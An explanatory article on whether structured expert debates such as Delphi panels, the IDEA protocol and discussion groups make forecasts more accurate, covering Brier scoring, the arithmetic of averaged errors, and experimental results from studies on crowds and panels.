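# Do structured debates among experts make their forecasts more accurate?

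## What is a structured debate, and how is a forecast scored?

People who need a forecast but have little data often ask experts. A conservation agency may want to know how much of a reef will bleach next year, an intelligence service whether a foreign leader will lose office, or a ministry when some technology will arrive. The experts rarely agree. Whoever asked them can collect their answers privately and average them, or have the experts argue first and collect their answers afterwards. The argument takes days or weeks of expert time, and people mostly hope it will make the forecast more accurate.

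A structured debate is an exchange of reasons among forecasters under set rules about who speaks, what they share and when they give their estimates. If each person writes down a private estimate before the debate and another estimate after it, an outsider can compare the two once the outcome is known and see whether the debate helped. An ordinary committee meeting produces only a final number, so nobody can tell whether the discussion made it better or worse.

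### The formats, from least interaction to most

When experts don't interact, each answers alone and an analyst combines the answers into one forecast by a rule such as the mean or median. In *The Delphi Method*, a RAND Corporation study, Dalkey (1969) pointed out that this beats picking one expert at random almost as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the experts are forecasting the year of an event, and the true year is later than their median. The median is then closer to the truth than the half of the group who named earlier years, and closer than anyone who overshot by more than the median undershot. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, a review of methods for eliciting numerical estimates from experts, say 5 to 12 experts are enough for a fairly robust average, with little gain beyond that. In Dalkey's study, error was still falling at 29 people,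 but his subjects were students guessing almanac facts.

A small step up is to show people each other's numbers and nothing else. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of this in a contest to forecast world events, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Some of the forecasters worked alone but could see the spread of everyone else's probabilities and revise their own at any time. This is an easy way to learn what the crowd thinks, but people may copy the most common number and contribute nothing of their own.

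A Delphi panel answers a questionnaire in several rounds. Panelists answer anonymously, and between rounds an organizer sends them a statistical summary of the group's answers. The median of the final answers, or a similar figure, becomes the panel's view. Dalkey and his colleague Olaf Helmer introduced this use of repeated rounds with controlled feedback in 1953. Dalkey thought face-to-face meetings were spoiled by the influence of whoever talks most, by talk that serves the speakers' interests instead of the problem, and by pressure to conform. Anonymity and the filtering of answers through an organizer were meant to remove these problems. In the simplest version, panelists never argue with each other, so Delphi is a rather limited form of debate.

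In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts make private estimates before and after a group discussion. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, then how sure they are that the range contains the truth. The extremes come first so that people consider them before settling on a number. A facilitator shows the group its answers and has the members sort out different readings of the question and test one another's evidence. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and an analyst averages these. The discussion does not aim at consensus. In SHELF, another established protocol, the experts instead try to agree on one probability distribution, so there are no individual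 second estimates to score.

Discussion teams skip most of these steps. In the geopolitical contest, groups of up to 25 people shared a website for months, where they posted news articles, reasons and criticisms. Each member kept a personal forecast and could change it at any time. An analyst can average these forecasts at any date. The organizers scored each team by the median of its members' scores because they thought a median would cause less friction than a mean.

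A persuasion tournament gives participants incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that make other people's forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known one in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) went through four stages over four months, producing individual forecasts with written rationales.

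An adversarial collaboration is a joint project between people who disagree, first used to settle scientific disputes. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out a protocol in which the opponents agree on a test beforehand, say which results would change their minds, have a neutral arbiter record those predictions and hold the data, and publish together. The journal later noted in an *Erratum* (2001) that Edwin Locke had already done much the same with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. The Forecasting Research Institute applied the idea to forecasting in a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Twenty-two people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical, spent eight weeks looking for cruxes. A crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's forecast on the question in dispute. This format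 produces a list of cruxes and a forecast from each side.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them briefing materials, put them in small moderated groups, let them question experts, and then repeat the survey to see how opinions have changed. Many of the questions are about what a government should do, and only the factual ones can be checked against later events.

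### Scoring a forecast

A forecast that gives a probability is harder to score than one that gives a date, because a forecast of a 70% chance is not exactly wrong if the event doesn't happen. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better.

Mellers and colleagues score a forecast by taking the difference between the probability given to each possible outcome and the result (1 if that outcome happened, 0 if it did not), squaring each difference, and adding the squares. A forecaster who says 90% yes, and therefore 10% no, on a yes-or-no question scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not. Scores run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer.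 A forecaster who says 50% gets 0.5 whatever happens.

Other researchers count only the probability of the event itself, which gives a scale from 0 to 1 and halves every score on a yes-or-no question. Both versions appear even in accounts of the same contest. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest's metric as a single squared deviation, which would give the 90% forecaster 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it did not. A score of 0.2 is good on the 0-to-2 scale but mediocre on the 0-to-1 scale, so scores from different papers should be compared only after checking which scale each one uses.

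| Stated probability | Happens (0–2 scale) | Does not happen (0–2 scale) | Happens (0–1 scale) | Does not happen (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0002 | 1.96 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score on the scale from 0 to 2 is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she says 90%, she can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50. In general, someone who believes p and states q has an expected score of 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²], which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

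Calibration is a separate quality that measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Ranges can be checked in the same way, since someone's 80% intervals should contain the true value 8 times in 10. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked people about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef and counted how often the true value fell inside each person's interval.

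A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative, though. Suppose half of 100 questions turn out yes. A forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.50, because she hasn't separated likely events from unlikely ones. Another says 80% on fifty questions, 40 of which turn out yes, and 20% on the other fifty, 10 of which turn out yes. She is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.32, because she has separated them. For interval forecasts, Hemming and colleagues measure informativeness by the width of the range, since anyone can capture the true value with a wide enough range.

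A score on one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 60%. One time in ten the event doesn't happen, and the better forecaster then scores worse, 1.62 against 0.72. Over many such questions the better forecaster averages 0.18 and the other 0.36, but it takes many questions for that difference to show. The questions should also be fairly independent, because one surprise can ruin a dozen related forecasts at once. Where forecasters choose their own questions, some will pick easy ones, so Mellers and colleagues standardized the scores within each question before comparing people.

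### Three results and three yardsticks

After a debate, the participants may agree more, their individual forecasts may be more accurate, or their combined forecast may be more accurate. A small calculation shows that these are different results.

Suppose one forecaster says 90% and another says 50%, and after talking they both converge on the average, 70%. Their average individual score improves from 0.26 to 0.18 if the event happens, and from 1.06 to 0.98 if it doesn't. They would have improved this much whatever they said to each other, because all they did was meet in the middle. The combined forecast was 70% before and after the conversation, so an organizer who had always planned to average their answers gained nothing.

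If the forecaster at 50% gives way instead, both end at 90%, and the combined forecast moves from 70% to 90%. Its score improves from 0.18 to 0.02 if the event happens and worsens from 0.98 to 1.62 if it does not. The forecasters agree completely in both cases, so agreement alone does not show whether the forecast has improved. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that opinions on Delphi panels usually drew together markedly from round to round, but this does not show whether they drew together around the truth. Discussion also does not always lead to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the persuasion tournament left the specialists and the superforecasters about as far apart as before.

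An obvious way to judge whether a debate improved accuracy is to compare people's estimates afterwards with their first ones. Hanea and colleagues stress that without a second round of individual estimates, it is hard to know whether discussion improved anyone's judgment. The weakness of this comparison is that time passes between the rounds, so estimates can change for reasons other than the discussion. In the geopolitical contest, the average score of untrained forecasters who worked entirely alone improved from 0.44 in a question's first week to 0.31 in its last, because the deadline was closer and more news was available. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, six of the worried participants lowered their estimates of the risk during the project, and three of the six attributed this to the attention AI had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

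A stricter test compares the debated forecast with the average forecast of people who never talked, ideally people randomly assigned to work alone over the same period. This accounts for the passage of time. It also avoids the common mistake of comparing a group's forecast with a single person's. The average of any set of probabilities scores at least as well as its members do on average, even if they have never met, so beating one person doesn't show that the debate helped. Even the stricter comparison can mix several causes. The Good Judgment Project, the team that won the geopolitical contest, beat the plain average of its control group, whose members worked alone, by 60%, but it had also trained its forecasters, singled out the best of them and used better statistics to combine their answers.

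Forecasts can also be compared with a mechanical rule that uses no judgment, such as "no change", which predicts that next year's figure will equal this year's, or "the trend continues", which extends the recent line. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at 38 questions from the persuasion tournament whose answers had arrived. Individual participants failed to beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals, showed weak signs of beating "no change", and did not beat "the trend continues". This was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and on such questions these rules are hard to beat, however good the arguments are.

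## Why might discussion help or harm a forecast, and what do experiments show?

When forecasters simply adopt the average of their forecasts, their combined forecast does not change. Simple arithmetic about errors explains why, and it makes most of the experiments on discussion easier to interpret.

### How the errors of a group combine

Take several people who estimate the same quantity. The squared error of their average equals the average of their squared errors minus the variance of their estimates, where the variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. With estimates x₁ to xₙ, mean m and true value T:

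(m − T)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − T)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − m)²

The proof splits each person's error, xᵢ − T, into the sum of (xᵢ − m) and (m − T). Squaring this sum and averaging it over the group gives the variance plus the squared error of the mean, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, call this the diversity prediction theorem. It holds for any set of numbers, whether or not people have copied each other, and for probabilities if T is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't.

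If the true value is 100 and five people estimate 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, their average is 110, which has a squared error of 100. Their individual squared errors are 900, 100, 100, 900 and 2,500, which average 900, and the variance of the estimates is 800. The table shows the same five people after several possible conversations.

| What happens | Estimates afterwards | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
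|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 70, 90, 110, 130, 150 | 900 | 800 | 100 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 90, 100, 110, 120, 130 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| A good argument moves the 150 to 110 | 70, 90, 110, 130, 110 | 420 | 416 | 4 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the 150 | 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 | 1,100 | 200 | 900 |
| Everyone adopts the 150 | 150, 150, 150, 150, 150 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |

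When everyone moves halfway to the mean, individual error falls by two-thirds, but an organizer who uses the average forecast gains nothing. The good argument reduces individual error less, to 420, but removes almost all of the group's error. A researcher who scored only individuals would therefore wrongly prefer the first conversation. The variance falls in both cases, so a loss of diversity is not harmful in itself. It makes the group's forecast worse when individual errors fall by less than the variance does.

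Many members of a crowd may still beat its average, because this arithmetic guarantees less than enthusiasts for the "wisdom of crowds" sometimes expect. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) covers almost 10,000 forecasting exercises on economic indicators. The crowd beat all its members in fewer than 2% of the exercises, and beat most of its members in fewer than 70%.

Averaging works best when people make different mistakes. Let each forecaster's errors have variance s² over many questions, and let the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n errors is n times s², plus n(n − 1) times r·s² for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

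(s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors, r, is zero, the average of a hundred forecasts has a hundredth of the variance of one forecast. If r is 0.3, averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance to 37% of a single forecast's, averaging a hundred reduces it to 31%, and it never falls below 30% however many are averaged. A hundred forecasters with that correlation are worth a little over three independent ones. According to *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that the performance of an average depends on both the expertise of a panel and the independence of its members. Discussion spreads knowledge among forecasters, which makes each of them more accurate, but it also spreads mistakes, which raises r.

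Sometimes almost everyone starts with the same mistake. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an audience in Buenos Aires whose average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344.4 meters, close to the true 324. Their average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, but the true figure was 134. Stafford assumes that people went by the famous emperors they could remember. Averaging removes random errors, which researchers call noise, but it doesn't remove a shared bias like this one, however many people answer. To correct it, someone has to bring in a fact or better reasoning.

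### What talk can add and what it can spoil

An argument helps most when listeners can check it. If a panel is forecasting whether a parliament will pass a law by June 30, and one member points out that the parliament goes into recess on June 10, the others can check the calendar. They don't need to trust her or count how many people agree with her.

Discussion can also bring together facts that different people hold. *Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) gives the example of one person who knows only that an animal swims and another who knows only that it flies. Together they have a much better chance of guessing that it is a duck. Pooled facts can even justify a forecast more extreme than anyone held beforehand. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each then learns a separate, independent fact that raises her forecast to 70%. Each fact multiplies the odds by 7/3, so if they shared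 all three, they could justify odds of 343 to 27, or 93%, while averaging their forecasts would still give 70%.

Groups often fail to share information that only some members have. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with students who had to choose among imaginary candidates for student president. Suppose the best candidate has eight merits and a rival has four. Each of four members knows all four of the rival's merits but only two of the better candidate's, and no two members know the same ones. Everyone arrives preferring the rival, although the group collectively knows that the other candidate has more merits. In the experiment, groups mostly discussed facts that every member already knew, and most groups whose information was divided this way chose a weaker candidate. A forecasting panel is in the same position when all its members have read the same newspaper and each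 also knows one thing the newspaper left out.

The order in which people speak also matters, because people tend to stay too close to the first number they hear, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If the person at 150 in the table speaks first and the others move halfway toward her, the squared error of the average rises from 100 to 900.

Speaking in turn can also set off a cascade, even among sensible people. Suppose each person holds a private clue to a yes-or-no question, and each clue is right two times in three. If the first two people both say yes, the third should say yes even when her own clue suggests no, because two clues outweigh one. Others then can't infer her clue from her answer, so everyone after her is in the same position. The first two clues are both wrong one time in nine. If the first two people disagree, a later pair can start a cascade in the same way, and overall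 a long line of speakers settles on the wrong answer one time in five. A majority vote of a hundred private clues would almost never be wrong. This is a strong reason to collect private first estimates before anyone speaks, as the IDEA protocol requires.

Some people go along with a group merely to avoid standing out. Becker's 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes a 1955 experiment in which Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard compared people who could see each other with people who exchanged answers anonymously. Both groups conformed, but the anonymous group conformed less, which supports keeping Delphi panels anonymous. Groups also tend to follow whoever sounds sure, so the effect of discussion depends a good deal on whether the confident members are the accurate ones. Ike Silver and colleagues have studied this question.

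Discussion often pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. Members who lean toward yes mostly bring arguments for yes, so everyone hears new reasons for the side they already favored. Whether polarization is a fault depends on how much the members' evidence overlaps. Three people at 70% with three separate facts are right to move to 93%. If all three read the same article, they should stay at 70%, because moving to 93% would count that article three times. If they move anyway and the event doesn't happen, the group's Brier score is 1.73 instead of 0.98 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better.

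### Other people's numbers without their reasons

Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing other people's estimates, without any discussion, affects a person's own. They sat 144 students in Zurich in separate cubicles, twelve to a session, and forbade them to communicate. Each student estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. Between rounds, the students saw no one else's answers on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and everybody's answers on the last two. Students earned money for estimates within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, so they gained nothing from agreement itself.

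Students who saw other answers moved much closer together, while the error of the combined estimate hardly changed. This roughly matches the row of the table where everyone moves halfway to the mean. "Undermine" is therefore a strong word if an organizer only wants the combined number. The harm is to anyone who relies on the range of answers, because the range narrowed and left the truth nearer its edge. The students also became more confident, though as a group they were no more accurate. A minister who treats close agreement among advisers as a sign of certainty would make the same mistake.

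How the answers were combined mattered a lot. A few students guessed far too high, so the plain mean of the first estimates for murders was 838, when the true figure was 198. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates, was 174.

Accuracy also depends on who sees whose estimates. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a control condition or to one of two kinds of network, and had them estimate quantities such as the number of gumballs in a jar. People in the networks saw other members' numerical estimates but could not discuss them. In decentralized networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate even as opinions grew more alike. In centralized networks, where a few people had far more influence than the rest, the group's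 answer moved toward those few people's estimates and was as likely to get worse as to get better.

Convergence alone can't explain why the decentralized groups improved, because the mean stays the same if everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward it. The researchers found that people who started out more accurate moved less. In the table's example, if the 90 and the 110 don't change while the other three estimates move halfway to the mean, the average shifts from 110 to 108 and its squared error falls from 100 to 64.

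Becker did not find this gain when he ran a similar experiment with financial forecasts. Individuals became more accurate, but the groups converged on the mean of their first estimates, so the combined forecast was no better than before. He acknowledges that the groups may have been accurate to begin with, or that noise in the financial data may have hidden a small effect. Even so, this result is more relevant to forecasting than the one about gumballs.

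A network's effect also depends on how people's first estimates are distributed, as Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a reanalysis of four datasets covering 2,885 people. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion, that there is no general answer to whether influence helps because it depends on how accurate and diverse the estimates are beforehand. An organizer can see how diverse the first estimates are, but she can't see how accurate they are until the event has happened.

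### One minute of argument

Participants in the studies above did not give reasons for their estimates. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, let people discuss their answers. Their subjects were the Buenos Aires audience that undercounted the Roman emperors, 5,180 people at a TEDx event, and one of the researchers gave instructions from the stage. People first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

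On the questions that groups discussed, people's second estimates had 31% less error than their first ones. The average of four group answers, which came from twenty people in total, had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. Twenty people could do better because averaging 1,400 separate guesses removes nearly all the noise, so nearly all the remaining error is bias, and the groups' agreed answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first guesses.

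The answers of one or two groups were no more accurate than the average of the same number of people's first guesses, but combining several groups improved accuracy. Discussion brought opinions within each group closer together and moved the groups further apart, which Navajas and colleagues connect to group polarization. As a result, people from different groups made more independent mistakes than people from the same group. When the researchers drew each person from a different group, the error of the average was 26% lower than when they drew whole groups. This evidence suggests that an organizer with 25 experts would do well to hold five small, separate debates.

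The researchers also asked whether the groups had really argued or had just combined their numbers. They applied seven mechanical rules to the first estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and the groups' actual answers were more accurate than those any of the rules produced. In a follow-up with 100 students, again in groups of five, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 as a description of what they had done, well above any other description.

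The main results, however, come from only the 280 groups with complete data from all five debaters, or 1,400 of 5,180 people. Each group also had a sixth member who only wrote down its answer, and 946 of these people handed in their sheets, so most groups were left out. The 280 groups may have been more attentive than the rest. The comparison with undiscussed questions is also imperfect. Reconsidering those questions improved the averages by less than 3%, but every group discussed the same four questions, and discussion may have helped more on those than it would have on the others.

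### Puzzles, facts and matters of taste

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser*, tested larger groups with several kinds of question. At a science festival in eleven French cities, 1,958 visitors, in 33 groups averaging 59 people, each worked on a single problem. They thought in silence for about five minutes, writing down an answer every minute, then talked for ten minutes with the people sitting around them.

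Two of the problems were logic puzzles. In one, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The puzzle doesn't say whether Linda is married, but the answer is yes either way, because if she is, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. The share of correct answers rose from 12% to 84% with discussion. On the other puzzle, a version of the well-known bat-and-ball problem, it rose from 41% to 91%. Only 2 of the 13 groups had a correct majority before talking, and all 13 did afterwards. One person who sees the solution can explain it to their neighbors, who can explain it to theirs.

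Results on the factual questions were more mixed. When asked how many elevators the Empire State Building has (73), most people guessed too low. Discussion raised their guesses, which cut the average individual error from 55 to 48 and improved the average answer in all six groups. On the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup (145), the average individual error fell further, from 96 to 52, but the average answer improved in two groups and worsened in two. People had mostly given up their extreme guesses, as when the five people in the table move halfway to the mean. This made individuals more accurate without consistently giving the organizer a better number.

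The remaining two problems were ethical. In one, participants had to decide how much money a worker should get for losing a little finger in an accident. Mercier and Claidière expected discussion to change these answers no more than solitary thinking did, and they report that result. They put the details in a supplement and drew no strong conclusion, because the problems had no correct answers.

None of the 33 groups stayed silent throughout, so part of the improvement might have come from extra time. An earlier experiment by the same researchers and a colleague, with groups of 11 to 25 students, makes this less likely for logic problems. Students who talked with their neighbors improved faster than students who could only see their neighbors' answers for the same length of time.

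Discussion can also build agreement around a mistake. Burdea and Woon had 250 students judge whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true or false. Groups of five decided by majority vote, and in some sessions they could first exchange text messages for up to three minutes. Chat raised the overall share of correct group decisions from 53% to 60%. It doubled the share from 22% to 44% on hard statements, where fewer than 40% of people had leaned the right way before any contact, but lowered it from 92% to 83% on easy ones, where more than 60% had leaned the right way.

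Majority votes on easy statements became less accurate even though individual votes became slightly more accurate, going from 77% to 81% correct. Correlated errors are the likely cause. If five people vote independently and are each right 77% of the time, their majority will be right 92% of the time, which is what the silent groups achieved. At 81% each, the majority would be right 95% of the time. The groups that chatted reached only 83%, barely above the accuracy of a single member, so their members must have nearly always voted the same way.

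Voting as a block was less of a handicap on hard statements. When each person is right only a third of the time, a majority of independent votes is right about one time in five, because voting magnifies whatever tendency the individuals have. The chatting groups were right 44% of the time, the same as their individual members. Some of their gain came from better-informed votes, and some came from voting as a block, which kept the majority from magnifying individual errors. The researchers sorted the statements into easy and hard after the fact, and they call that part of their analysis exploratory. A forecaster also can't tell before the event which kind of question she has.

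### Forecasts of real events

Two studies tested laypeople on events that had not yet happened. In *Democratic forecast*, Dezecache, Dockendorff and colleagues (2022) tested whether the finding that a few small debates can beat thousands of separate guesses also holds for predictions. They found that organized small groups predicted the future better than individuals or crowds did.

*Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online* (Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan, 2021) reports an experiment that used eight questions from a national forecasting tournament, such as whether Turkey's president would suffer a significant disruption to his leadership by the end of August 2018. Volunteers gave a probability, then revised it after a brief web search on their own. Next they discussed the question online in a group of about 5 or about 25, and gave both a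 private final forecast and a group forecast.

Searching alone did not help. In a statistical model, the typical individual Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale was 0.22 at first, 0.24 after the search and 0.15 after the discussion. The groups' median forecasts also improved, by more than half. Among people with similar backgrounds, several separate discussion groups of five had a combined score of 0.07, against 0.16 for a single group of 25. Among people with more varied backgrounds, the small groups had no such advantage, scoring 0.10 against 0.09.

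Eight questions are very few, however, and there was only one large group of each type to compare with the small ones. A bigger problem is that seven of the eight events did not happen, according to the list of questions in an earlier draft, *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*. Anyone who had answered 10% to every question would have had an average score of 0.22. Discussion could therefore have improved scores just by making people more doubtful that dramatic things would happen, without giving them better insight into politics. The draft mentions a separate analysis meant to rule this out, but a set of questions with more events that happened would be a far better test.

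### Where forecasting falls between puzzles and taste

Argument seems to help most when listeners can check it. In logic puzzles, one person with the right answer is enough to convince the group, while a vote without discussion can be badly wrong. Matters of taste have no right answer, so reaching agreement doesn't make people more accurate. General knowledge questions fall in between. Nobody in the group can prove how many elevators a building has, but they can reason about floors and waiting times, which sometimes moves the whole group closer to the truth and sometimes only gets rid of the wild guesses.

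A panel can settle some parts of a forecast during discussion, such as what exactly would count as a yes, how often similar events have happened before, and whether a news report that one member remembers is real. Discussion should improve the combined forecast on these parts, particularly if members know different things. Nobody can check other parts before the deadline, such as how seriously to take a general's threat or whether this year is really different from the last ten. On those parts, it is hard to tell a persuasive member from a correct one, and anchoring, cascades and polarization are most likely to distort the forecast. Most forecasting questions are therefore closer to trivia than to logic problems, whose answers can be demonstrated, and the part that nobody can check grows with the forecast horizon.

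Almost all participants in these experiments were laypeople, mainly students and visitors to public events, and most were answering trivia for a few minutes. Experts who debate for weeks have more information to pool, because each knows more facts that the others lack. But they have often trained in the same places and read the same reports, so their errors may be strongly correlated before anyone speaks. With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of ten experts provides less information than three independent experts would.

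## Do Delphi panels and similar expert procedures beat a simple average?

An organizer who wants a simple average can email a questionnaire to ten experts and have a forecast within days. A Delphi panel needs at least one more round of answers, and the IDEA protocol also needs a facilitator and a good deal of the experts' time. Researchers have compared procedures like these with simple averages since the 1960s, so there is some evidence about whether the extra work makes forecasts more accurate.

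### How a Delphi panel works

Dalkey ran his main tests of Delphi at RAND in 1968. He paid university students, mostly from UCLA, to answer questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. He wanted questions that the students couldn't answer from memory but could reason about, with answers he could check in an almanac.

Each student first wrote down an answer privately, and the answers often differed by a factor of ten thousand. The organizers showed everyone the median and the quartiles (the two values that bound the middle half of the answers) and asked for new answers. In some experiments, they also asked students whose new answers fell outside the middle half to write down their reasons, then edited and circulated these before a third round. The panel's answer was the median of the last round, so nobody had to give way, as people often do in the meetings Dalkey distrusted.

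After feedback, the panel's median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, further from it on 51 and unchanged on 80. None of the 11 groups worsened on more questions than it improved on. But the gains in accuracy were small, and much smaller than the fall in disagreement, so Dalkey concluded that his panels had converged too much. When the first median was close to the truth, the second tended to be slightly worse.

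Dalkey also had one group read the written reasons between rounds while another saw only the numbers. The reasons did not make the panel more accurate. This is only limited evidence against the value of argument, because students guessing how many telephones there are in Africa have few good reasons to offer one another.

His case against meetings rests on a few small experiments. In one, ten graduate students formed two groups of five, and each group answered 20 questions, half by discussion and half by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaires gave the better answer on 13 questions and the discussions on 7. If the two methods were equally good, chance would favor the questionnaires at least that heavily about one time in eight. In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the group's figures and answered again, then talked in groups of two or three and answered a third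 time. The median answer improved on eight questions and worsened on four after the feedback, then improved on nine and worsened on eight after the discussions.

Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell that is more relevant because it involved real forecasts. Graduate students, some with business experience, predicted 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups did better on 13, and groups that were free to use any method did better on 2. Campbell then had the teams meet and agree on some of the forecasts. The meetings made the Delphi groups' forecasts worse on 7 of 9 indicators and the other groups' forecasts better on 6 of 9. Perhaps discussion helps people who start with poor forecasts and hurts people who start with good ones, as chat helped with the hard true-or-false statements and hurt with the easy ones.

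### Delphi's record in later studies

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi panels were more accurate than the averaged judgments of people who never interacted in 12 studies and less accurate in 2, with 2 ties. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in 5 studies and less accurate in 1, with 2 ties. They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

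The score against averages is unlikely to be luck, since a coin would favor Delphi by at least 12 to 2 less than one time in a hundred. A coin would match or beat the score against meetings about one time in nine. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, dropped two of the studies of meetings because those studies did not measure accuracy on numerical questions, which left a score of 3 to 1 with two ties. These tallies also count a tiny gain the same as a large one and can't include unpublished studies. When the average comes from the panel's own first round, as in Dalkey's experiments, the gain also includes any improvement people would have made just by answering twice.

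Rowe and Wright were cautious about their own result. The typical laboratory panel consisted of students with similarly limited knowledge, who answered almanac questions and saw only a median or mean between rounds, without reasons. Delphi's inventors had meant it for experts who know different things. Rowe and Wright thought a panel that followed the original idea might do better, but the studies they reviewed could not show whether it would.

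Graefe and Armstrong's own experiment is one of the better comparisons made since. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, most with four to six members, and gave each group ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Eleven groups met face to face and agreed on answers. Eleven used Delphi software, which showed everyone's estimates and comments before a second and final round. Eleven were "nominal groups", whose members wrote down private estimates, discussed them in person and then privately estimated again. The last eleven traded in prediction markets, where the price of a contract serves as the group's estimate. Graefe and Armstrong had asked eight researchers for predictions beforehand, and none expected ordinary meetings to beat any of the structured methods.

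The four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi did better than the meetings on two questions and about as well on the other eight, while the markets did worse than the meetings on three questions and better on none. Delphi beat the simple average of the estimates people had made beforehand, but nominal groups and markets barely improved on it. The students liked talking in person best and trading least, so an organizer who needs the group to accept the result has a reason to hold a meeting anyway.

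The result for nominal groups matters most for what follows, because their procedure is nearly the same as IDEA's. But Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which nobody would have special knowledge, so the students had little information to pool. The students also had only an hour for ten questions, so discussion had little chance to help. The thesis *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* also reports a field experiment on long-term forecasting problems, in which prediction markets and Delphi did equally well.

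### The IDEA protocol, which lets experts talk

ISPOR's *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report on health-care decisions, lists modified Delphi and IDEA among five protocols in common use. IDEA differs from Delphi mainly in letting experts talk to each other directly. It allows only one discussion and one revision.

The main reason to bring back conversation is that written summaries leave misunderstandings in place. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues mention a Delphi exercise that had long delays, possibly because the experts could not ask each other or the organizers what a question meant. The drawback of discussion is that people usually learn who holds which view. IDEA tries to limit this problem by keeping the second estimate private, so an expert can ignore a dominant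 colleague without having to say so.

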